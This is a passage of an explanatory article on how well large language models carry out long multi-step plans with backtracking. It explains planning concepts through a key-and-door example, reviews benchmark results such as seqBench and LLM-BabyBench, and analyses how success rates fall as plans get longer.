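# Can large language models carry out long plans that require backtracking?

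## What is a multi-step plan with backtracking, and how can it be tested?

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A delivery route and the solution to a sliding-block puzzle are both plans. Researchers have written planning programs since the 1960s, and most work on problems stated in a formal language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn to continue text, and people ask them for a list of steps, often in ordinary English. Early models failed at this even on small problems. Newer ones do far better, but how much better depends on the kind of problem and on how the tester runs the test and marks the answers.

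Long plans are hard when each action depends on earlier ones, and presumably harder when reaching the goal requires returning to earlier states.

### A plan in four rooms

Four rooms, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, with a door between each room and the next. An agent (a robot, say, or a character in a game) stands in B and has to get to D. The door from C to D is locked, and the key lies in A. The shortest plan has six actions:

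1. Move to A.
2. Pick up the key.
3. Move to B.
4. Move to C.
5. Unlock the door to D.
6. Move to D.

Without the lock, the plan would take only two moves, first to C and then to D. The lock adds four actions and means the right first move leads away from the goal.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the agent's room, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is locked. There are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, but the agent can reach only ten of them because it cannot unlock the door without the key or enter D before the door is unlocked. A *precondition* is what must be true before an action is possible. For example, the agent must be in C and hold the key to unlock the door. The *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that the agent is in D.

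*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a function γ. γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and it is undefined if the preconditions of a do not hold in s. A sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T is *executable* if each action is possible in the state produced by the previous ones, so that s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) is defined at every step. It is a *valid* plan if the last state s_T is also in G. "Move to C, move to D" is not executable. "Move to A, pick up the key" is executable but not valid, because it does not reach the goal.

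Conventional planning programs, or classical planners, usually read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One PDDL file lists the types of object and the actions, with their preconditions and effects, and a second lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that classical planning assumes the planner knows the starting state, everything is visible and each action has one certain outcome. The four rooms meet these conditions if the agent has a map.

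### Two meanings of backtracking

The six-action plan goes through B twice. This is a *required return*, which no correct plan can avoid, because the key lies on one side of the agent and the door on the other. The agent returns to the same place but in a different state, because it now holds the key. A shortest plan never repeats a state. If it did, removing the actions between the two occurrences would give a shorter plan.

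*Search backtracking* happens while a planner is looking for a plan. The planner might start with "move to C, move to D", notice the lock, and go back to B to try another option. If it can see the whole map, it can avoid this false start by reasoning backward from the goal: reaching D requires opening the door, which requires the key, which is in A. The finished plan still returns through B.

An agent without a map may need both. If it sees only the room it is in, the move from B to C looks no worse than the move to A. If it tries C first, it finds the locked door and has to walk back through B to A, pick up the key and come all the way forward again, eight actions in total. Unlike abandoning a choice on paper, which takes only thought, this detour adds two moves.

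Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built tests of this kind in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. In one, a model is told which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect, which it can learn only by moving. It can either guess the missing connections and commit to a complete route, or plan only as far as the connections it has found. When a move fails, the model resumes planning from its current room rather than the starting room.

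Published work does not always keep the two meanings apart. Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) describe backtracking in *seqBench*, a set of key-and-door mazes, both as revisiting earlier states and as revising tentative paths. They measure it by counting the locked doors on the best route. In the one-key example they show the models, the key lies on the way to the door and the agent never enters a room twice. A higher count therefore means more preconditions to satisfy, but not necessarily more walking back or more search.

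### Long plans and large searches

The number of *required steps* is the number of actions in the shortest correct plan. *Branching* is the number of choices at each step. Either number can be large while the other is small. With b choices at each of d steps, there are b^d possible sequences.

A plan can be long without requiring any search. Suppose a hundred rooms are joined by one-way doors, and each room has a single exit. Getting from the first room to the last takes 99 moves, but there is only one possible route, so the only way to fail is to lose one's place. The game of 24 is much shorter but has many more possibilities. A player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24, which takes three operations. The first can be any of 36 (six pairs of numbers, and six ways to add, multiply, subtract or divide each pair), the second any of 18 and the third any of 6, so there are as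 many as 3,888 possible sequences.

A plan can be long without requiring search. Katz and colleagues point out that a fixed recipe solves every problem in Blocksworld, a standard test in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. The planner puts all the blocks on the table, then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. With hundreds of blocks, such a plan runs to hundreds of actions, and the planner never has to reconsider one. If the tester asks for the *shortest* plan, the recipe no longer suffices, and the problem becomes computationally hard (NP-complete). Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, whose problems require between 2 and 63 actions, call length "a poor proxy for difficulty". Their long plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms repeat one simple pattern, while some short Blocksworld plans involve subgoals that interfere with each other.

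Even the number of steps in a plan depends on how they are counted. seqBench has separate entries for the starting position, using a key, opening the door and rescuing the person at the goal, so the six-action plan above would have nine entries. A limit of 100 steps in one test is therefore not directly comparable with the same limit in another.

### How a language model produces a plan

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Plans are generated in the same way as any other text, with no explicit check that, for example, the agent holds the key. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) contrasts this procedure with conventional planners, which evaluate the constraints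 and effects of every action. A trained model may still have learned to track such things internally, which experiments can test. But a model that answers at once must choose its first action before writing any of the others, and it cannot erase a token it has written.

A *chain of thought* is text that the model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on all the earlier text, so a note such as "now in A, holding the key" can inform later steps. This helps with *state tracking*, which means keeping a correct record of the situation after each action. The notes also allow search backtracking. For example, the model can try the direct route, write that the door is locked, and try another route before giving its plan.

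At first, users got chains of thought by asking for them. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for chains of thought, its success rate on 40 solvable problems rose from 57.5% to 77.5%. It solved nine problems that it had failed before and failed one that it had solved. With so few problems and so many comparisons, the increase was not statistically significant after correction. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the four models they tested, did slightly worse when asked for chains of thought.

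A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write long chains of thought without being prompted to, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave 360 planning problems to three generations of OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, solved 205. The researchers think training for reasoning probably explains the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Reasoning can use many tokens, however, and on some problems Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. A tester who sets a lower limit may cut a model off before it answers.

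### Ways of running the test

In the simplest setting, as in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the model reads the problem and writes the whole plan at once, without tools. It has to keep track of the state from beginning to end, and a single omission, such as forgetting to pick up the key, makes the plan fail even if the rest is correct.

Alternatively, the model chooses one action at a time and receives a response from the environment after each. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, GPT-4o's best result fell from 77.5% when it wrote the whole plan at once to 40% when it acted step by step. They prove that acting step by step is no harder in principle in these tests, because an agent with enough turns can always read the problem, work out the whole plan privately and then carry it out. The rules of the test matter a good deal here. Any illegal action ended the run, and after a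 legal one the agent received only an acknowledgement. To see the new state, it had to ask, which the agents did before only 7.3% of their actions.

Huang and colleagues used a milder rule, under which an illegal action produces an error message and the agent may plan again, up to a fixed number of attempts. An agent that walks into the locked door in room C would fail outright under the strict rule, but under the milder one it would learn about the lock and could still succeed. Feedback can therefore raise a score by letting the agent repair its plan, while acting step by step can lower the score if the agent commits too early and cannot try again.

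Some tests also allow tools, which may include a classical planner. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models translate each problem into PDDL and passed the result to such a planner. On a set of delivery problems, GPT-5.4's score rose from 49.3% alone to 100% with the planner, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 96.8% to 97.5%. A score with a planner mostly measures how well the model states the problem, since the planner does the searching and state tracking. It also hides differences between models that are clear without the planner.

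### Ways of marking the answer

The main measure is usually the *success rate*, the share of whole problems solved, but what counts as solved varies. The table shows five answers to the four-room problem, each marked in four ways, with the six-action plan as the reference.

| Answer | Exact match | Any valid plan | Share of the reference plan matched before the first difference | Share of the answer executable before the first illegal action |
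|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six-action plan | Pass | Pass | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| To C, back to B, then the six-action plan | Fail | Pass | 0 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| To A, key, to B, to C, stop | Fail | Fail | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| To A, to B, to C, unlock, to D (no key) | Fail | Fail | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| To C, to D | Fail | Fail | 0 of 6 | 1 of 2 |

Ramezanali and colleagues mark by exact match with a reference plan, so a plan that reaches the goal after a detour counts as a failure. Their mazes contain no loops, so only one route joins any two rooms, which limits the alternative answers. Other problems may have many equally short plans because the order of some actions makes no difference, and Armony and colleagues consider a single reference plan too strict. If the reference plan is correct, a score under exact match can't be higher than it would be if any valid plan were accepted.

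If a test accepts any valid plan, a program can quickly check an answer by carrying out the actions one by one and seeing whether they reach the goal. Proving that no better plan exists can be far harder, so requiring the best plan makes the test harder for both the model and the grader.

Some researchers use another language model to mark answers. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each answer with a labelled solution, and when they repeated the marking on the same set of GPT-5.4 answers, the score on one task changed by 12 percentage points. They also found that some scheduling problems had several correct solutions but only one labelled as correct. Katz and colleagues advise against using models as judges for planning, and there seems to be little reason to use one where a checking program exists.

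Partial scores show how far a failed answer got. seqBench reports a progress ratio, the number of correct actions before the first error divided by the length of the reference plan. Armony and colleagues instead measure the share of the model's own plan that can be executed before the first violation. In their tests on scheduling satellite observations, run between June and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had a success rate of 39%. But 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans were executable throughout, against 74% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. Most of GPT 6 Sol's failed plans followed the rules but missed the goal, while most of Gemini's contained an illegal action. A plan can also be fully executable without making progress, for example if an agent keeps walking back and forth between A and B.

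In the same experiments, 5,479 of the 16,000 expected plans were missing or unreadable to the software. Armony and colleagues excluded them, which gives higher percentages than counting them as failures would. Scores also depended on how the problem was worded. On the larger Blocksworld problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90% when the prompt used PDDL and 0% when it gave the problem and one worked example in English. The average over all eight models was also 0% with the English prompt, so the most likely cause is the prompt or the software that read the answers, rather than Claude's ability to solve the problems.

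## What happens when a model must fetch a key before it can open a door?

seqBench is a good place to look for an answer, because Ramezanali and colleagues can vary the length of the plan, the number of locked doors and the amount of misleading information separately. Their paper appeared in September 2025 and mostly covers models from 2024 and early 2025. Every model they tested did worse as the plan got longer, and worse again as the number of locked doors went up. It is less clear how much of this comes from having to go back for a key, because the mazes do not always require it.

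### Building a maze backward from the goal

A program builds each maze in the reverse of the order in which the agent walks through it. It starts with a square grid of rooms and connects neighbouring rooms one pair at a time, skipping any connection that would close a loop. This leaves only one route between any two rooms. The program then places the keys and locked doors:

1. It picks a random room as the goal.
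2. It picks a random room for a key, one that it can reach from the goal without passing a locked door.
3. It locks a random door on the route between these two rooms. The key opens that door.
4. It moves to the key's room and repeats steps 2 and 3 from there, until the maze has enough locked doors.
5. It puts the agent in the room of the last key it placed.

The method guarantees a solution, since the agent always finds each key before it reaches the matching door.

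Suppose four rooms, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, and a side room, E, opens off B. The program picks D as the goal, locks the door between C and D, and puts its key in E. It then locks the door between A and B and puts that key in A. The agent starts in A, picks up the key there, unlocks the door to B and goes into E for the other key. It must then return through B to reach C and D. If the key to D had been in B instead of E, the agent could have walked straight from A to D, picking up both keys on the way. seqBench gives both mazes a backtracking count of two because each has two locked doors.

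With a single locked door, this procedure never creates a maze where the agent has to return to a room, because the agent starts in the same room as the key. The four-room problem in the previous section would become a simple walk from A to D. Ramezanali and colleagues show the models a solved example with three keys, and even that maze can be solved without entering any room twice. They label each maze with the length of the plan, the number of locked doors and the share of distracting facts, but not with how far the agent has to retrace its steps.

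The paper is also inconsistent about how the keys depend on each other. It describes a setting in which fetching a key never requires opening another door, but under the published procedure every key after the first lies behind a locked door, as the key in E does above. Two of the keys in the three-key example are also behind other doors. The dependencies do form a single chain. No door needs two keys, and the agent can open only one new door at any moment, so it never has to decide which key to fetch first. Ramezanali and colleagues mention more complicated arrangements as a possible extension.

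### From a maze to a list of sentences

The program describes the maze to the model in text, without a picture. Short sentences list which rooms connect, which doors are locked, which key opens each locked door and where the keys are ("Key 5 is in room E4"). Two more sentences give the positions of Bob (the agent) and Alice, whom he must rescue. The model must write out all of Bob's actions. The prompt also contains the rules, three solved mazes, advice on method and a request that the model rate its confidence and the maze's difficulty.

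Ramezanali and colleagues control three properties of the problem:

- **Required steps.** The program cannot set the length of the plan in advance. The researchers generate many mazes, on grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, and select those with the length they want.
- **Locked doors.** A maze can have from zero to seven on the shortest route.
- **Noise.** This is the ratio of distracting facts to true ones. At 0 there are no distracting facts, and at 1 there are as many of them as true ones.

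The main experiment used 40 × 40 grids with two keys and no noise. Each model tried 40 mazes at each plan length, five times per maze, for a total of 200 attempts per length. The models had no tools and got no feedback.

### How success falls as the plan gets longer

For all eight models in the main comparison, the success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of required steps, L. Ramezanali and colleagues fitted the curve

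P(L) = exp(−L / L₀)

where P(L) is the success rate and L₀ is a number that they estimated for each model. When L equals L₀, the success rate is 1/e, or about 37%.

Two numbers derived from L₀ are easier to interpret. One is *step accuracy*, the share of single steps the model gets right. If each step independently had the same chance p of being right, the model would get all L steps right with probability p^L. This matches the fitted curve if p = exp(−1/L₀). The other is the *50% length*, the number of steps at which the model solves half the problems. It equals L₀ × ln 2, or about 0.69 × L₀.

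| Model | L₀ | Implied step accuracy | 50% length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 85.7 | 98.8% | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.2 | 97.5% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.7 | 94.2% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2 | 90.7% | 7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 8.1 | 88.4% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.8 | 81.2% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0 | 77.9% | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.6 | 54% | 1 |

A small difference in step accuracy makes a large difference over a long plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash is only 1.3 percentage points more accurate per step than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it can handle plans about twice as long. It was also the only one of the eight models that ran with built-in reasoning, which may account for much of its lead. The figures for the weakest models come from the curve and don't correspond to any real maze, since the starting position and the rescue count as separate entries and no maze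 can be solved in one step.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, while Ramezanali and colleagues were finishing the paper. They added a graph showing that the success rates of GPT-5 and OpenAI's two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, also fall as plans get longer. The text gives no figures for these models, so the paper supports the claim that GPT-5 eventually fails too, but doesn't establish how long its plans can be.

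The paper interprets the decline as a sign of an architectural bottleneck, a limit that comes from how language models are built. The results give little support for this. All the models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, yet the best has an L₀ more than 50 times that of the worst. Size, training and reasoning must therefore matter a great deal, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not separated their effects from that of architecture. The researchers do show that the models are not running out of room to write, since a plan of 300 actions takes about 2,000 tokens and some of today's models accept a million.

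The fitted curve also disagrees with another of the paper's results. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it predicts a success rate of 63% at 40 steps and 56% at 50. But in a separate experiment on noise, which used the same grid size and number of keys, the model solved over 70% of mazes requiring 40 to 60 steps when there was no noise. Each point in that experiment covers 100 mazes, so the gap is probably not due to chance. If the true rate at 50 steps is 70%, the same formula gives an L₀ of 140 and a 50% length of 97 steps instead of 59. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

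### More doors, false facts and shuffled sentences

Ramezanali and colleagues tested models on mazes that required 40 to 60 steps and had zero to five locked doors, with 100 mazes for each number of doors. As the number of doors rose, all the models succeeded less often and completed a smaller share of the plan before their first error. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best throughout, but its success rate dropped noticeably. Most models either wrote more as doors were added or wrote a lot from the start.

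This is evidence that keys and doors make a plan harder even when its length stays about the same, but it doesn't show that backtracking does. Each locked door adds three entries to the plan besides the moves: picking up the key, using it and opening the door. With five doors, these make up 15 of about 50 entries, so the plan has fewer moves than one of the same length without doors. The models may be worse at handling keys than at moving from room to room. A better test of backtracking would compare mazes with the same plan length and number of doors but different amounts of backtracking. The published mazes should allow that comparison.

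Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from over 70% with no distracting facts to about 20% with as many distracting facts as true ones. Llama 4 Maverick started lower and also declined. Neither model wrote much more when there were more distracting facts, so they apparently did not reason for longer when the problem was harder.

Part of this drop may come from the noise itself, because the distracting facts can include connections that do not exist, which the researchers choose to be "plausible yet incorrect". A model probably can't distinguish such a sentence from a true one unless something else in the description contradicts it. A plan that uses a false connection could therefore make sense given the text and still count as wrong. If that happens often, the test at high noise measures luck as well as resistance to distraction.

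Shuffling the sentences without adding or removing any barely changed success rates. It lowered them more when there was also a lot of noise, but noise remained the main cause of failure. Adding more solved examples to the prompt helped slightly.

### How the plans go wrong

Models most often fail by leaving out a step they need. Ramezanali and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of actions in the model's plan that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct actions that appear in the plan. As plans got longer, Llama 4 Maverick's precision stayed high while its recall fell sharply, meaning that it seldom invented rooms or actions but skipped more and more of the ones it needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes left out the detour to collect a key, and no later step could make up for that mistake.

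Models also jump between rooms that have no connection. In one 40 × 40 maze with two locked doors, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a move that skipped several rooms and one of the doors, even though the description contained no distracting facts. In a smaller maze, a model collected a key correctly and then jumped to a room it could not reach from there. Both errors break rules the text states explicitly.

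The researchers also list needless detours among the reasons for failure, because a plan with a detour fails exact-match marking even when it works. This is odd in a test of backtracking, since a planner may have to backtrack to recover from a wrong turn.

Ramezanali and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was substantially more likely to go wrong at step 5 in an 80-step maze than in a 20-step one. If the model had a fixed chance of error at each step, the likelihood would be the same in both. Its first errors moved toward the beginning of the plan as the total length increased, and more noise had the same effect.

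The step accuracies in the table above are therefore at best averages, and would not hold for plans of every length. If the error rate rises with total length, the success rate would also be higher than the fitted curve on shorter plans and lower on longer ones. That could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the curve predicts at around 50 steps.

The researchers think the expected complexity of the whole problem affects the quality of the reasoning from the start. But the first steps of a long route may also be harder to find. In a maze, the right first turn depends on where each path leads, and a model has more dead ends to rule out if the next key is 40 rooms away than if it is five rooms away. The model would then be failing to find a route rather than losing track of one it had already found, although the researchers describe the search in their mazes as minimal. Their experiments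 do not separate these explanations.

### Can models work out the missing steps?

*LLM-BabyBench* (Choukrani, Malek and colleagues, 2025) tests models with keys and doors in a richer setting, adapted from BabyAI, a grid world for training agents to follow instructions. It contains up to nine rooms, with coloured keys, doors, balls and boxes. The models get a full text description, including the coordinates of every object. Unlike seqBench's procedure, BabyAI sometimes generates impossible tasks, such as one in which the only green key was behind the locked green door. The researchers left out such levels.

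The reported scores for "unlocking" range from 82.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, through 63.1% for GPT-4o, to 4.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores measure state tracking rather than planning. The model receives a complete list of actions and has to predict where the agent ends up and which way it faces, so it doesn't have to work out that the agent needs a key. The same models score similarly on navigating mazes (85.5%, 69.9% and 2.8%), so there is little sign that the doors caused much trouble here, although the two categories share some levels.

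The models do write plans in another of the tasks, but only for walking around obstacles to an object, with no keys. Any sequence that reaches the object counts as a success. Choukrani and colleagues found that the best reasoning models solved nearly 80% of problems on an 8 × 8 grid. None solved more than half on 16 × 16 or 24 × 24 grids, and the best model on a 32 × 32 grid, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about 20%. Grid size mattered much more than the number of obstacles. The researchers tested only five layouts for each setting, so the percentages are rough. Still, the results show that success can fall steeply as the grid grows, even when the agent has nothing to fetch and can take detours without penalty.

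A third task comes closest to testing whether a model can tell that it needs a key. The model has to break an instruction into subgoals, such as going to an object, picking it up or opening a door, and a conventional program then carries them out. The program can add any subgoals the model leaves out, but the researchers can limit this help.

One instruction is to open a green door and then put a yellow ball next to a red box. The model needs to write about five subgoals with help from the program, and 22 without it. The agent must pass through several doors to get the ball, carry it part of the way, and put it down. It must then fetch a blue key, open another door, and go back for the ball before taking it to the box. The plan requires backtracking, but neither the key nor the return for the ball is in the instruction.

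Choukrani and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many subgoals the program had to add to a literal translation of the instruction. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 32B ever produced a list that worked without help when the program had to add seven to nine subgoals, and no model did when it had to add ten or more. This result is stronger than the unlocking scores, but it covers more than keys, because the missing subgoals also include opening unlocked doors and moving objects out of the way. A single omission also makes the whole list fail. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the result may well not hold for models from late 2026.

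### Moving one step at a time with a map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on a much simpler task. The model was given a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time. A locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to collect a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

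GPT-OSS-20B is one of the models whose success falls with length in seqBench, so the contrast reflects differences between the tests. The route in the key-and-door grid was short, with a limit of 30 moves. The model saw an up-to-date map before each move, so it did not have to remember where it was and could recover from a wrong move. It picked up the key automatically by stepping onto it, so it could not forget to take it. A model that can fetch a key under these conditions understands what the key is for, but it may still leave the key out when it has to write 80 actions in one go.

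A model may pick up a key even when it doesn't need one. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Its success rate stayed high, at 98.9%, but 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. On another map, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and sometimes acts on this association even when the task gives it no reason to fetch one.

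On the map with two routes, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, or 75.5% in a version without the key. It therefore did worse on a map with no locked door than on the map where it had to fetch a key. Layout seems to matter more than whether the model must fetch a key. In the researchers' tests without keys, the share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. It also fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on those with the most walls, which, like seqBench's mazes, contain no loops. These percentages are not comparable with the step accuracies for seqBench, because a suboptimal move here doesn't necessarily lead to failure.

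Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model for the causes of its errors. They trained *probes*, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the best probes identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. They placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but were poor at locating walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed map, so many errors may come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a poor choice of route.

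This interpretation calls for caution. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true map better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%), so the probes evidently miss some of the model's information about the map. In preliminary tests, changing the activity in a single layer also did not change the model's moves. The probes found only a little information about future moves. Before the model wrote its reasoning, a probe correctly predicted all of the next five moves in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

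The model did much worse when the researchers hid the parts of the map that it had not yet seen. It walked into walls, went back over its own path for no reason and headed for dead ends it already knew about. More reasoning did not fix this. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a far stronger model from late 2025, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models seemed to consider only the next move from their current position and rarely what they had already tried. Arghal and colleagues give no success rates for this version, which they dropped from the main study. The unnecessary detours are the opposite of the failure in seqBench, where models skip a detour they need.

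### What newer models do with mazes

The seqBench paper tests no model newer than GPT-5, so it does not show how 2026 models would do. The closest recent results come from mazes given to models as images. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes with medium reasoning, 92 with low reasoning, and 15 without reasoning. GPT-5.4 solved 91 with medium reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79.

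Some models of about the same age did much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 solved between 2 and 6 of the mazes, whether or not they reasoned first, and the later Opus 4.7 solved about 30. The models had to read the maze from an image, so a low score could reflect poor vision as much as poor planning. The results for GPT-5.5 show that a 2026 model can solve most of the mazes if it can reason first. But the mazes do not appear to contain keys or locked doors, so the results don't show that it can keep track of a long chain of keys.

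*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) presents a harder test, in which some mazes have a switch that opens a gate elsewhere, much like a key and a door. Three models had to see the maze and move through it themselves. In the main evaluation, they succeeded in only 6 of 150 attempts. A Claude model solved 4 of its 50 mazes, and a Kimi model and a Qwen model solved one each. None of the solved mazes had a switch and gate, and none required more than 45 actions.

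This fits the idea that preconditions make mazes harder, but six successes are too few to show it. The models failed all 60 attempts on the largest grids, and the test stopped 139 of the 150 attempts because the agent was no longer making any measurable change. In half of the attempts, the agent never got closer than about 47 actions from the goal. Most of these failures probably have more to do with trouble seeing the maze and moving through it than with forgetting to use a switch.

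## What shape does the fall in accuracy take?

Ramezanali and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to their maze results. Accuracy follows such a curve if a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, regardless of what came before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting n steps right is then pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it would complete 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

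### Why small gains in step accuracy matter

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this rule to calculate the *horizon length*, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
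|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, −ln(p) is almost the same as the error rate, 1 − p. The 50% horizon is therefore about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors out of ten, so the model can handle plans ten times as long.

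Progress can look slow on short tests while the length of feasible plans grows quickly. Doubling the 50% horizon from 8 steps to 16, then 32, then 64 requires step accuracy to rise from 91.7% to 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%. Each gain is about half the one before. At the same step accuracy, a user who needs 99% success instead of 50% is limited to plans about 69 times shorter.

### Must errors compound?

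Yann LeCun used the same rule in 2023 to argue against language models in general. Suppose each token has a probability e of making the answer unacceptable, and no later token can correct it. An answer of n tokens is then acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as answers get longer, however small e is. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is acceptable 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 0.005% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a different kind of model could avoid the problem.

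The arithmetic is correct, so the replies concern its assumptions. One reply is that most tokens have little effect on the plan. In the four-room problem, a model has only six actions to get right, and it doesn't matter whether it writes "go to A" or "move to A". The n in the formula should therefore count only the tokens that affect the plan. But the number of those tokens still grows with the length of the plan, so the chance of success would still fall exponentially, though more slowly.

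A stronger reply is that models can notice and repair mistakes in a chain of thought, even though they can't erase tokens. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective step accuracy is 99.9%, and its chance of success falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69.

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models arithmetic procedures to carry out and found some evidence that an error does not always lead to a wrong answer. Ten of the models usually showed their working, and seven of these reached the right answer despite a wrong step in 12% to 20% of cases. The models may not have corrected the error in all of these cases, since a wrong value does not affect the answer if no later step uses it. The models rarely changed an answer after giving it, and counting any later answer as well as the first raised accuracy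 by only about 0.03 percentage points on average.

In practice, how far models can get matters more than whether success eventually falls. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single answer. Even if it succeeded only half the time at that length, the rule would imply an accuracy of 99.97% per step. This result shows that e can be small enough for LeCun's argument to matter little at lengths of practical interest, though it doesn't refute the argument, which doesn't depend on any particular value of e.

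### Falling faster or slower than the rule

Under the rule, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at 50 steps should succeed 81% of the time at 100 steps and 35% of the time at 500.

Success falls faster if step accuracy declines as the task goes on. Sinha and colleagues found that it does decline, even when they gave the models the full plan. This happened partly because models that had already made mistakes became more likely to make others.

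The success rate can also drop suddenly. A model with constant accuracy per step could not succeed 90% of the time at 50 steps and only 5% of the time at 100. Such a drop suggests a cause beyond occasional mistakes. The model may have reached its token limit, stopped early or met a problem that requires much more search. In the tests by Panda and colleagues, the share of outputs with a readable answer was about 25 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5, so some of the fall in accuracy came from missing answers.

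Averaging has the opposite effect. If one model has a step accuracy of 99% and another has 90%, they succeed 95% and 59% of the time at 5 steps, an average of 77%. At 50 steps the weaker model almost always fails, but the stronger one still succeeds 61% of the time, so the average is 31%. Applying the rule to the 77% average would predict only 7%. Each model follows the rule exactly, but their average doesn't, because nearly all the successes at greater lengths come from the better model.

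This probably explains much of the result that Panda and colleagues report. Average accuracy across their 15 models was 63% at 5 steps and 20% at 95. If accuracy were the same at every step, 63% at 5 steps would imply 91.2% per step and a success rate of about 0.02% at 95 steps. The actual rate was more than a thousand times higher. The same calculation based on the 95-step result gives 92% at 5 steps, well above the actual 63%.

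Accuracy varied widely by model and by type of problem. Six models lost more than 55 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps, while Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 7B were close to zero throughout. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where the numbers can become enormous. On problems in which every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 33.6%, again far more slowly than the rule predicts.

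The same study also measured the share of steps that models completed before their first mistake, with quite different results. Among the ten models that usually showed their working, the average share fell from 88.8% in the shortest procedures to 28.4% in the longest. A constant step accuracy of 96% would produce nearly the same fall, from 89% to 25%. The match may be a coincidence, since this too is an average over models of unequal ability. But it shows that a slow decline in final accuracy is poor evidence that models become more reliable as they work through a procedure.

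### A proposed limit of 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that step accuracy worsens because of how language models are built, and that this limits what the models can do on tasks that require an exact record of the state. In their main test, a model must put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps needed to solve it, which ranges from 1 to 60. Any sequence of swaps that produces the right order counts as correct.

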